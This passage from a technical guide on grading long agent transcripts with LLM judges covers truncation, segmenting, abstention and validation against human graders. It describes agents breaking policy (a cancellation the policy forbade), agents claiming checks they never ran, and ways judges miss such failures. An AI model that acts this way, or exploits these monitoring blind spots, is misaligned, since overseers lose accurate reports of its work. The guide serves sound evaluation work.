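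These results are compatible with the translation study, because Domhan and Zhu regrouped the same text while Chen and colleagues compared different outputs, and a longer report may also cover a harder subject. The same caution applies to *TRAIL*, where judges were worse at locating errors in longer records (a correlation of −0.38). MultiChallenge found no trend in the tested models' scores with the number of turns, so a longer conversation doesn't always make the original task harder. A team can check whether length matters for its own task by plotting its judge's agreement with people against transcript length.

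A long answer can mislead a judge by looking thorough. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Splitting the response might not help, since most of the pieces would look fine. Giving the judge a written question about the orientation problem would work better.

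### A whole run in one request

The best current judges can do well without any shortening. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the judge reads a whole desktop run at once. The runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. For each step, the judge has to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and assess whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it, and whether the step completed it.

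GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was 94.1% accurate at judging whether the agent had completed a subgoal. Human reviewers who labelled the runs independently scored 95.6%. The judge did worse on other questions, as the table shows. The table's scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

| Question about each step | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
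|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Length alone can't explain the weak scores, because the judge answered all four questions about the same runs. The judge was too optimistic about feasibility, labelling only 5.1% of steps as pursuing something impossible, compared with 15.3% for people. People also agreed with each other less on feasibility and progress, so those two questions are harder.

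Accuracy depends on the reasoning setting as well as the model. With reasoning switched off, Sol judged 83.8% of subgoals correctly, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached 91.2% at its highest setting. Based on the published totals, a run cost about 5 cents with Luna and 82 cents with Sol.

The team had started with much smaller requests. At first they sent one for every combination of step and subgoal, or about 500 for an average run. They then tried one request per step, with a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. They moved to a single request after noticing that the separate ones mostly reused the same information. The final prompt requires an entry for every step, which may prevent the short answers that Domhan and Zhu saw, although the team didn't test this separately.

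### Cuts that nobody notices

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges predict which of two pieces of code a developer had preferred. Several judges had context windows of only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so the team truncated the longer prompts and reported the results separately.

| Judge | Code completion: full prompt | Code completion: truncated | Chat: full prompt | Chat: truncated |
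|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 | 47% | 18% | 33% | 22% |
| Skywork Critic | 49% | 32% | 52% | 51% |
| Prometheus 2 | 34% | 21% | 37% | 24% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 55% | 100% | 46% | 54% |

The scores for the first three judges are low partly because a verdict apparently had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Most judges did worse on truncated prompts, but those prompts were also the longer ones and may have been harder even without truncation.

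The 100% score is suspicious. For code completion, the team had kept only cases in which the developer chose the second suggestion, so a judge could get every case right by always picking the second, even if truncation had removed both suggestions from its prompt. That may not be what happened here, but an implausibly high score is as much a reason to inspect the prompts as a low one.

Mittal and colleagues knew which prompts they had cut, but a team whose harness cuts prompts without reporting it sees only the verdicts and can't tell from the scores that anything is missing. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025), most of the automatic scorers had a limit of 512 tokens for the source and translation combined. They performed steadily on sources of up to 256 tokens and rapidly got worse on longer ones, but they still returned a number for every translation.

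The harness can run two easy checks. It can compare the number of tokens it prepared with the number the provider reports receiving. It can also insert a different code word at the start, middle and end of a test transcript and prompt the judge to repeat all three.

If the model under test saw a shortened text, the judge should see it shortened in the same way. For example, if a search tool returned only the first 500 lines of a file, the judge should read the same 500 lines. Given the whole file, it might penalize the model for ignoring line 700.

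### Cleaning the log first

A team can start by removing text that isn't evidence. *TRAIL*'s token counts are for raw JSON logs, which include field names, identifiers and timestamps for every event. Logs of this kind can also store the full conversation again each time the agent calls its model. If a run has 50 steps of equal length and the log stores the whole history at each one, the log is about 25 times as long as the run. The repeats can be removed without losing any evidence.

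The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues describes this preparation as part of building a database of logs. It recommends standardising formats, filtering out sensitive information and adding metadata, such as a write-up of the correct solution when the analyst is looking for unintended shortcuts. In their example, which used cybersecurity tasks, they also removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of runs on each evaluation.

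Removing incomplete runs is risky if the aim is to find failures, because the agent may have repeated the same steps until it reached its token limit. Dubois and colleagues themselves suggest sampling runs that hit such limits, as these can reveal problems with the tools or the task. Labelling incomplete runs and counting them separately is safer.

They also advise reading transcripts by hand before building an automatic grader. A person should read some in full and only the start and end of others, and should include transcripts of different lengths, since behaviour may vary with length. For a moment of interest, reading about five turns on either side can be more useful than reading the entire transcript. Reading by hand shows the designer where failures tend to appear, which helps them decide what can be cut.

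### What each method loses

The table lists six common ways to shorten what the judge reads in one call when the cleaned transcript is still too long. Its last column uses the refund desk example from earlier sections.

| Method | What goes in | What the judge reads | Failures that can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the head and tail | the first and last messages, up to a limit | the request, the opening steps, the last steps and the reply | a refund to the wrong customer halfway through |
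| Cap tool results | every step, with long results cut short | the full sequence of actions with partial results | a "no refunds" clause near the end of a long policy |
| Select steps | the steps that match a rule or a search | a few steps in full | a failure in a step that the rule didn't anticipate |
| Summarise | the full run, which another model reads first | a short account of the run | a $45 payment that the summary calls "the refund" |
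| Split into segments | the full run, in pieces | one piece per call | a mismatch between facts in different pieces |
| Let the judge search | the full run, through search and reading tools | whatever it decides to open | anything it doesn't look for |

Keeping only the beginning and end of a transcript works for criteria the judge can assess from the last few messages, such as whether the agent answered the customer's question. It works poorly for judging how the agent carried out a procedure, since most of the procedure happens in the middle.

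Capping tool results keeps the order of events. Subramanian used caps in another test, in which judges assessed 292 runs by web agents. The judges saw each step's web address and action, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of the final page, but no screenshots. They ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 87% to 93% of the time. The language-model judges detected needless repetition with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but scored only 27% to 34% for unwanted side effects.

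Repetition is visible in the list of actions, which the caps left intact, but a side effect may show up only on an intermediate page that the judges never saw. The caps might not be the cause, because only 19 runs had side effects and Subramanian did not test the judges on uncapped runs. Still, this is the pattern to expect when a judge has all the actions but few of the results. A designer who uses caps should also mark each cut in the text, for instance by giving the number of characters removed, so that the judge doesn't mistake a shortened result for a broken tool.

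Selecting steps works best when the rule relies on the log's structure. A program can find every call to the payment tool because the harness records the tool's name. Searching for wording is less dependable. Dubois and colleagues searched their cybersecurity runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. They found a few but missed others because models refused in many ways.

Showing the judge only selected steps can also cause false alarms. A judge that reads the payment but not the earlier eligibility check may conclude that the model skipped the check. One remedy is to give the judge a complete list of the tool calls in order, one line each, and the full text of only the selected steps.

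Summarising can save more space than the other methods, but it adds a second model that can make mistakes. The summariser decides what is important before the judge sees anything, and it may present a claim as a fact. If the agent wrote "eligibility confirmed" without checking, the summary might read "the agent confirmed eligibility", and the judge could not tell that no check took place. The summariser should therefore get the judge's criteria, cite step numbers, and keep what the agent claimed separate from what the tools returned. None of the studies in this section compared verdicts on summaries with verdicts on the full runs, so a team that relies on summaries needs to make that comparison on its own transcripts.

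### Splitting a run into segments

Segments let the judge read everything, but the team has to combine many verdicts into one. Suppose it splits each run into 20 segments and fails the run if the judge flags any of them. Suppose also that the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound segments, and that these errors are independent. A sound run then passes only if all 20 segments pass:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18% of sound runs therefore fail, although the judge assesses 99% of sound segments correctly. If the errors tend to occur in the same runs, fewer sound runs fail.

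The false-alarm rate also grows with the length of the run. Under the same rule, it is about 5% for 5 segments and 33% for 40. A slow but careful model would look less reliable than a fast one, even if neither broke a rule.

Reducing the share of sound 20-segment runs that fail to 1% would require a judge that wrongly flags only one sound segment in 2,000. The team could instead fail a run only if the judge flags at least two segments, which lowers the share to 1.7%. But a single wrong payment usually appears in just one segment, so this rule would miss many real failures. Sending each flagged segment to a second judge with more of the surrounding transcript usually works better. If the second judge clears nine out of ten false flags, about 2% of sound runs still fail. The team then has to check that the second judge doesn't also clear real failures.

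Some failures don't appear in any segment. Suppose that the eligibility tool authorises a refund of $40 at step 12. The customer then asks about two other orders, and at step 58 the model pays $45 for the kettle. The two steps fall in different segments:

| Segment | What the judge reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–20 | the tool authorises $40 for the kettle | no fault |
| Steps 21–40 | questions about a late delivery | no fault |
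| Steps 41–60 | the model pays $45 for the kettle | no fault |

A stricter prompt would not solve this, because the last segment would read the same in a run where the tool had authorised $45.

Overlapping segments help a judge connect two steps only if both appear in the same segment. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, a scorer that moved a sliding window over the text did slightly better on long documents than a similar scorer without one. But an overlap of a few steps would not connect step 12 with step 58.

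A better approach is for the judge to extract facts from each segment before anyone decides whether the run failed. It would record "authorised $40, kettle order" from the first segment and "paid $45, kettle order" from the last, and a short program could compare the amounts. Like written questions, this works only for facts the designer thought to ask for.

Detecting a skipped step requires a different rule for combining the answers. Most segments of a sound run contain no eligibility check, so its absence from one segment isn't evidence of a failure. The run fails only if the check appears in none of the segments before the payment. This rule can miss failures: if the judge wrongly reports a check in 1% of segments and there are 20 before the payment, about 18% of the runs that skipped the check will pass. A program that looks for the tool's name in the log avoids this problem.

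### Letting the judge search the transcript

An agentic judge can search a long transcript much as a human investigator would. You et al. describe a judge that repeatedly chooses a check based on what it knows, carries it out, and adds the result to its notes, then gives a verdict based on those notes. In the kettle case, it could list the tool calls, open the $45 payment, search backwards for the authorisation, and find that the amounts differ. It needs to read only a few steps in full, however far apart they are.

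The survey distinguishes judges by how much freedom they have. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, some plan their checks after reading the case, and some revise the plan based on what they find. A fixed sequence would be enough for this refund rule, because the judge can find the authorisation for every payment and compare the amounts. Runs would also be easier to compare, because the judge would check the same things each time. More freedom is useful when nobody knows in advance what the failure will look like, but the judge may then run different checks on each pass and reach a different verdict.

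More freedom also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In their survey, You et al. compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly tested whether judges agreed with preferences between responses, so they provide little evidence of whether a judge can find one bad step in a very long run. You et al. call for benchmarks that test how reliably judges seek out evidence.

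The main risk is that the judge stops too early. One bad payment is enough to fail a run, but passing it requires some assurance that none of the payments are bad. A judge that opens three of five payments and finds nothing wrong may still pass the run with a confident explanation. The harness should record every search the judge makes and every step it opens. A program can then reject any "pass" verdict from a judge that did not open all the payments.

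## Handling unclear and missing verdicts

A run still needs a grade when a program rejects the judge's verdict for skipping some of the payments. The same is true when the judge answers "can't tell", contradicts itself on a second call, or returns nothing. These cases have different causes, and showing the judge more context fixes only some of them, but a harness may group them all together or silently turn them into passes or fails.

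### Why a verdict is missing

| Cause | Example from the refund desk | Does a fuller view help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view lacks the evidence | the judge must say whether the agent checked eligibility, but sees only the reply | yes, if it adds the missing part | check that part with a program |
| The criterion allows two readings | the agent must "confirm that the order qualifies", and it read the policy but never ran the eligibility tool | only if the added text settles the meaning | rewrite the criterion |
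| Repeated calls disagree | the judge passes a transcript once and fails it once | sometimes | find out why, or make more calls |
| The harness can't parse the answer | the judge writes three paragraphs and stops before the verdict | no | retry, or simplify the answer format |
| The call fails | the provider times out, or the transcript is too long | no, and it can make things worse | retry, or shorten the transcript |

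Disagreement between calls often comes from one of the first two problems. The judge may be guessing without the evidence, or interpreting a vague criterion differently each time. Comparing the explanations from the two calls can show which. Some of the variation has neither cause. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how inconsistent judges are with themselves across several text-generation tasks.

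The harness can count unparseable answers and failed calls on its own. It can detect missing evidence and vague criteria only if the judge has a way to report them. Anthropic advises telling the judge to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each dimension of a task. That way, if one judge returns "Unknown" on eligibility, the team can still get a verdict on politeness from another.

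Two such answers are better than one because they call for different fixes. A judge that answers "not enough evidence" should name what is missing, and one that answers "depends on the reading" should state both readings. Neither option helps if the judge doesn't detect the problem, and a judge that sees only the reply may pass a polite one without flagging that the earlier context is missing.

### What each rule does to the score

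Suppose a model has P passes, F fails and U unclear runs, or n runs in total.

| Rule for unclear runs | Resulting score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count as fail | P / n, the lowest possible | the model takes the blame for the judge's faults |
| Count as pass | (P + U) / n, the highest possible | failures disappear |
| Drop | P / (P + F) | unclear runs may fail more often than the rest |
| Ask again | somewhere between the lowest and highest | if the judge is guessing, chance decides |
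| Show more context | somewhere between the lowest and highest | the judge may be stricter or more lenient with the new view |
| Send to a person | somewhere between the lowest and highest | it is slow, and people may disagree too |

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each model has 1,000 runs:

| | Passes | Fails | Unclear | Drop unclear | Count as fail | Count as pass |
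|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 640 | 300 | 60 | 68.1% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 660 | 330 | 10 | 66.7% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

Model A leads if the team drops the unclear runs, and model B leads if the team counts them as fails. Dropping them amounts to assuming that A's unclear runs would have passed at the same rate as its clear ones, or about 41 of 60. That is optimistic if the unclear runs are mostly long, complicated ones in which the model ran into problems.

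Say that a of A's unclear runs and b of B's really passed. A is then ahead if

640 + a > 660 + b, or a > 20 + b

A has 60 unclear runs and B has only 10. A wins if more than 30 of its unclear runs passed, and B wins if fewer than 20 of them did, however B's 10 turned out. Reading the 70 unclear transcripts would show which one won, and is much less work than grading all 2,000.

A team should therefore report each model's unclear rate and both bounds on its score. Model A scores between 64.0% and 70.0%, with 6% unclear, and model B scores between 66.0% and 67.0%, with 1% unclear. Because these ranges overlap, a team can't tell from the verdicts which model is better. The bounds also don't account for the judge's possible mistakes on the runs it graded, or for sampling error, which with 1,000 runs is about three points either way for each score.

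A team may still need a single number, for instance to decide on a release. If approving a bad model would be worse than rejecting a good one, the cautious choice is to count unclear runs as fails. In a test that measures how often a model misbehaves, this means counting them as misbehaviour. The team should choose the rule before it sees the scores, so that it can't pick the rule that favours a particular model.

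Before applying any rule, the harness should retry failed calls and unparseable answers a fixed number of times. It can then rerun the "not enough evidence" cases with the missing context added. It should also regrade some of the clear runs with the added context, to check whether the judge becomes more or less strict. If a criterion can be read two ways, the team needs to rewrite it and regrade every run, because the judge may have chosen one reading without saying so in the runs that looked clear. The log should always keep the first answer, so that repeated attempts don't hide how often the judge was unsure.

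### A study that checked its tie rule

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) sets out these rules in unusual detail and tests whether one of them affected the results. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change the database of an airline or a shop. A written policy specifies which changes the agent may make. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 90 tasks three times with no safeguards and three times under each of three increasingly strict sets of safeguards, for 2,160 episodes in total.

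Four automatic graders scored every episode:

- *Native scoring*, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with a correct solution.
- The *judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript.
- The *policy-aware judge* is the same model with the policy added to its prompt.
- The *boundary evaluator* is a short program that checks two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

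The judge received only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript was still longer than 12,000 characters, the harness kept the beginning and end and replaced the middle with a marker. The prompt nevertheless described this as the full transcript, and the judge could answer only "pass" or "fail".

The harness called the judge twice per episode. It treated an unparseable answer as a fail with zero confidence, and a tie between the two calls as a pass. Im describes this as a majority vote, but with two calls, one pass is enough. If one answer is unparseable, the other call therefore decides the verdict. The rule for unparseable answers determines the verdict by itself only when both answers are unparseable, and the episode then fails.

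Passing every tie could make a less consistent judge very lenient. Suppose a judge passes a given run 30% of the time. If we call the judge twice and count ties as passes, the run passes 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. If we take the majority of three calls, it passes about 22% of the time.

The rule hardly mattered in this study because ties occurred in only about 2% of episodes. The policy-aware judge's log has 49 ties in 2,168 entries, including eight trial episodes. Im rescored the 120 episodes that people had labelled, once counting ties as fails and once using only the first call. No figure for agreement with the human labels changed by more than 1.8 percentage points.

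### Clear verdicts that were wrong

The larger errors were in verdicts that looked clear. The judge gave the same verdict on both calls in 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring marked as failures.

In 11 of the 120 labelled episodes, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify under the policy, and the agent politely cancels it. Im calls this a premature commitment. The judge passed all 11, or 10 if ties count as fails. The policy-aware judge also passed all 11, while native scoring and the boundary evaluator failed all 11.

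The shortened transcripts were an obvious suspect, since 57 of the 120 exceeded the 12,000-character limit. Im repeated the grading with complete transcripts and then with stronger judges:

| Grader | Premature commitments passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
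| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |

Restoring the missing text made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts. Adding the policy had little effect on the two weaker judges, but with it GPT-5.6 Sol caught every premature commitment but also failed 73% of the fully correct episodes. A judge needs the policy to recognise a forbidden cancellation, but supplying it didn't produce a usable judge here. Sol was also less steady, with ties in 11 of its 240 verdicts, compared with 4 of 240 for each of the other two models.

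There were only eleven cases, and all the judges came from OpenAI. The boundary evaluator requires someone to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the program can't determine whether the agent made the right one. It passed 25 labelled episodes in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

The same study includes a rejection that more context probably would have prevented. In the set-ups with safeguards, a verifier model checked each change before the agent could make it. The verifier read the 20 most recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one shop episode, the agent tried to modify a pending order, which the policy allowed. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never saw it. It rejected the change five times, objecting from the second time on that the status "is not confirmed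 by the conversation". The harness then blocked the change and ended the episode.

The verifier had in effect counted missing evidence as a fail, and asking it again could not help while the same truncation removed the same field. It had named the missing fact in its objection, so a harness that checked for such objections could have fetched the full tool result. The study was not rerun with a repaired verifier, so it is unclear how many other rejections had this cause.

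### When both verdicts are defensible

Im's annotators read the criterion in two ways. At first, they agreed on whether the agent had complied with the policy in only 65% of episodes. They then settled one open point, deciding that an agent complied if it had corrected its missteps by the end of the conversation. This evidently didn't make the criterion clear. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.3 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

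Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study *rating indeterminacy*, where a single rater may consider several ratings of an item correct. They distinguish two sources. *Ambiguity* comes from missing context, as when a remark could be an insult or a joke between friends, and more context can resolve it. *Vagueness* comes from an incomplete definition of the property being rated, such as "toxic", so reading more of the conversation won't resolve it.

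Most validation studies use *forced choice*, in which each rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. Forced choice loses information, as two invented runs with ten raters each show:

| | Only "pass" is reasonable | Only "fail" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5 raters | 5 raters | none | 5 pass, 5 fail |
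| Run 2 | none | none | 10 raters | 5 pass, 5 fail, if they choose evenly |

The raters disagree about the first run and all agree that either verdict would do for the second, but their forced choices are identical for both runs. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task is *fully specified*, meaning it offers an option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "Maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable is enough.

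The lost information matters when a team chooses a judge, because people and models may resolve doubt differently. If people pass borderline runs when forced to choose and the judge fails them, the two will disagree on every borderline run, even if they would have ticked the same boxes. Another judge may match people's forced choices more often but be worse at recognising which runs are borderline.

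In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one comparison of judges of toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first on response sets and second to last on forced choices.

The toxicity data in that example contain only forced choices, so the team had to assume what share of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The assumed share can change which judge looks best. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the decisions most consistent with the human ones if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or more. A team that wants to know which runs are borderline should therefore collect "Maybe" answers from its own raters.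 This need not cost more. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with the "Maybe" option selected judges about as well as three ratings per item without it.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the verdicts should decide how to resolve borderline cases. Moderators of a children's forum may want to remove every comment that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading, while a researcher counting clear violations would leave out the borderline ones. Recording "Maybe" lets both use the same verdicts. Counting every "Maybe" first as a pass and then as a fail gives the same two bounds as before.

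### Judges that abstain and escalate

A judge can also abstain whenever its confidence is too low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the cut-off so that the remaining verdicts meet a target for agreement with people. Their judges choose the better of two responses, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority of human annotators. With a confidence cut-off λ, the guarantee has the form

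P(the judge agrees with people | its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the team sets λ using a limited sample of human labels that may be unrepresentative by bad luck. With α and δ both at 10%, the team can be 90% sure of having a cut-off at which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

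To find the cut-off, the team has people label a calibration set (500 items in the main experiments). It starts with a very high λ, such as 0.999, counts the disagreements among the items that clear it, and uses that count to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers λ in steps for as long as the bound stays at or below α.

For example, if 200 items clear a cut-off and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the cut-off is acceptable for α = 10%. A lower cut-off lets through 300 items with 27 disagreements. The observed rate of 9% is still under the target, but the bound is about 11.5%, so the team keeps the higher cut-off. The observed rate alone can be unreliable. When Jung and colleagues used only that rate to set a cut-off for GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries, the cut-off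 met a 90% target in just 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The method also needs a useful measure of confidence. Asking the judge how sure it is and using the probability it gives its own answer both overstate how often people will agree. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the results. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to about 10.

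When a cheap judge abstains, a stronger one can take over. In the main tests, Mistral 7B judged first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own cut-off. If the last judge also abstained, the item got no verdict. With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, the three judges gave verdicts on 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. With an 85% target on chat responses, they gave verdicts on 63.2% and met the target in 91.0%. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every chat item alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

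Those models are obsolete, but the procedure works with any judge. It assumes that the calibration items resemble the ones the judge will grade later, though the guarantee still held when the two sets contained responses from different models. Changing what the judge sees alters both its verdicts and its confidence, so the team would have to set the cut-offs again.

The guarantee doesn't cover items where every judge abstained, which made up 44% of the summaries. Dropping that many would leave a score for the easier items only, and counting them all for the model and then all against it would put the bounds 44 points apart. A team that uses this method therefore needs people to grade these items. One person per item may not be enough, because the judges tended to abstain where people also disagreed more. On chat items, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority where the judges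 gave a verdict, compared with 82% where they abstained.

The guarantee is also an average over all judged items, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide a rare kind of failure that the judge confidently passes. Im's judge passed 10 of the 11 premature commitments on both calls, so sending every tie to a person would have caught only one.

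## Comparing the judge with human graders

Designers also compare the judge's verdicts with those of human graders, because running the judge again can't reveal a failure that it passes every time. Studies usually report the comparison as a single agreement figure, and what that figure means depends on what the graders read.

If human graders read only what the judge sees, their labels test how well the judge reads that material. A disagreement suggests that the judge misread the evidence or applied the criterion differently. These graders can't catch a failure that is missing from the material, such as a skipped eligibility check when they read only the reply. Graders who read the full transcript can catch such failures, and the judge's misses then count as errors. Their labels therefore also test whether the judge sees enough of the transcript to grade it correctly.

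### Graders with the judge's information

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests agents that read images and call tools on a simulated device. Three experts labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team deliberately gave them "exactly the information available to the LLM judge", including its instructions, the criteria for completing each task and a list of changes to the database. They wanted to compare the experts with the judge without differences in information affecting the result.

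The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.782. The main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had a kappa of 0.709 with their majority verdict, so it agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. Three other judges graded the same runs:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Missed failures (of 56) | False alarms (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 2 | 12 |
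| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 2 | 18 |

A team that picked the judge with the highest agreement would choose Qwen, which passed five times as many failures as Sonnet did. Ma and colleagues kept Sonnet because they preferred a judge that errs towards failing a run.

Their judge read the whole conversation, every tool call and result, and all the images, so it had much more context than a judge that reads only the reply. The 86% figure still can't show a mistake in the completion criteria, because the experts used the same criteria.

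A second judge in the study checked whether the simulated user had behaved sensibly. It agreed with a human grader on 77% of runs, but its kappa was only 0.142. Passing every run would have given 90% agreement, because the grader found only 10 failures. The judge caught 4 of them.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also gave human graders the same material as the judge, but both saw far less. The benchmark tests memory systems with questions about agent runs that average about 57,500 tokens. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads only the question, a reference answer and the system's answer. At least two people labelled each of 300 answers from GPT-5.2 using the same three texts, and the judge agreed with them 92.67% of the time. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.83. The judge caught 88 of the 95 answers that the human graders labelled wrong and rejected 15 of the 205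 they labelled right.

This result validates the comparison of answers with references, but not the references themselves. If a reference names the wrong file, the judge and the graders will all reject a correct answer, and their shared mistake will count as agreement. Four other judges agreed with Qwen3-32B on 85% to 93% of the answers, but they relied on the same references. Annotators wrote the references from the runs, and a second annotator reviewed each set. Zhao and colleagues give no error rate for this process. One would be useful, because MT-Bench had faulty reference answers, and checking a few dozen references against the original runs would provide it.

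### Graders who saw more than the judge

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) tested whether web agents' answers were supported by what the agents had seen on screen. A vision model first turns each screenshot into text, including descriptions of icons and photos, and the later steps decide the verdict from that text alone. The human graders evidently used the screenshots too.

Human graders and LLM judges sorted 126 runs into four groups: the agent failed the task, gave a plausible answer without seeing the required evidence, saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed, or gave a fully supported answer. Three judges matched the human labels on 88.1% to 92.1% of runs, with kappas of 0.817 to 0.871.

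The human graders could see more than the judges, so evidence lost in the conversion to text shows up as disagreement. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round top and slim legs. The product photo supported this and the human grader accepted the answer, but the extracted text left those details out, so all three judges rejected it. Graders who read only the extracted text would probably have rejected it too, and the study would then have counted the error as an agreement. The main judge agreed with people 85.7% of the time on tasks that depended on visual cues, compared with 95.2% on tasks that depended on matching the user's wording to the site's.

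The graders and judges still used the same list of required evidence for each task. Nam and colleagues checked these lists by having two annotators write new ones for 50 tasks without seeing the originals. The two sets of lists were equivalent for 48 of the tasks.

Using the human labels as a common standard, the team could also compare different views. They kept the judge model and the runs the same and changed only the input:

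| What the judge read | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Screenshots in groups of eight | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The judge made much better use of the text than of the screenshots, even though the text contains less information. Same-view labels could not have shown this, because each view would have had its own labels and a judge could score well on a poor view just by reading it accurately.

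### One judge, two scores

Suppose that 60 of 200 runs fail on the full record, but 15 of those look sound in the shortened view that the judge reads. The graders make no mistakes with the evidence they have. The judge's verdicts are as follows:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure visible in the short view | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Failure hidden by the short view | 0 | 15 | 15 |
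| Sound run | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 47 | 153 | 200 |

Same-view graders fail 45 runs and pass the other 155, including the 15 hidden failures. Full-view graders fail all 60. The same 200 verdicts then get two quite different scores:

| | Against same-view graders | Against full-view graders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (42 + 150) / 200 = 96% | (42 + 135) / 200 = 88.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 64.6% | 60.6% |
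| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Failure recall | 42 / 45 = 93% | 42 / 60 = 70% |
| False alarms | 5 / 155 = 3.2% | 5 / 140 = 3.6% |

Both columns are correct. The judge assesses the context it is given well, but a team would be wrong to conclude from the left-hand column that its judge catches 93% of failures.

With both sets of labels, the team can also see what to fix. Of the 18 missed failures, the short view caused 15 and the judge caused 3. A better model or prompt could catch at most 3 without adding false alarms, while adding the missing evidence could catch up to 15. One person can supply both labels by recording a verdict on the short view before opening the full record. The order matters because nobody can judge the short view fairly once they know that the eligibility check never happened.

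### Correcting the failure rate

A team often wants to know how many of thousands of runs failed when no person has read them. The judge's flag rate is a biased estimate because the judge misses some failures and flags some sound runs. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that corrects for both errors when estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of runs the judge flags. Sensitivity, s, is another name for failure recall, and specificity, c, is the share of sound runs that the judge passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, flags come from failed runs that the judge catches and sound runs that it flags by mistake:

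p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge flags 47 of 200 runs, or 23.5%. With sensitivity and specificity from the full-view labels, the corrected rate is

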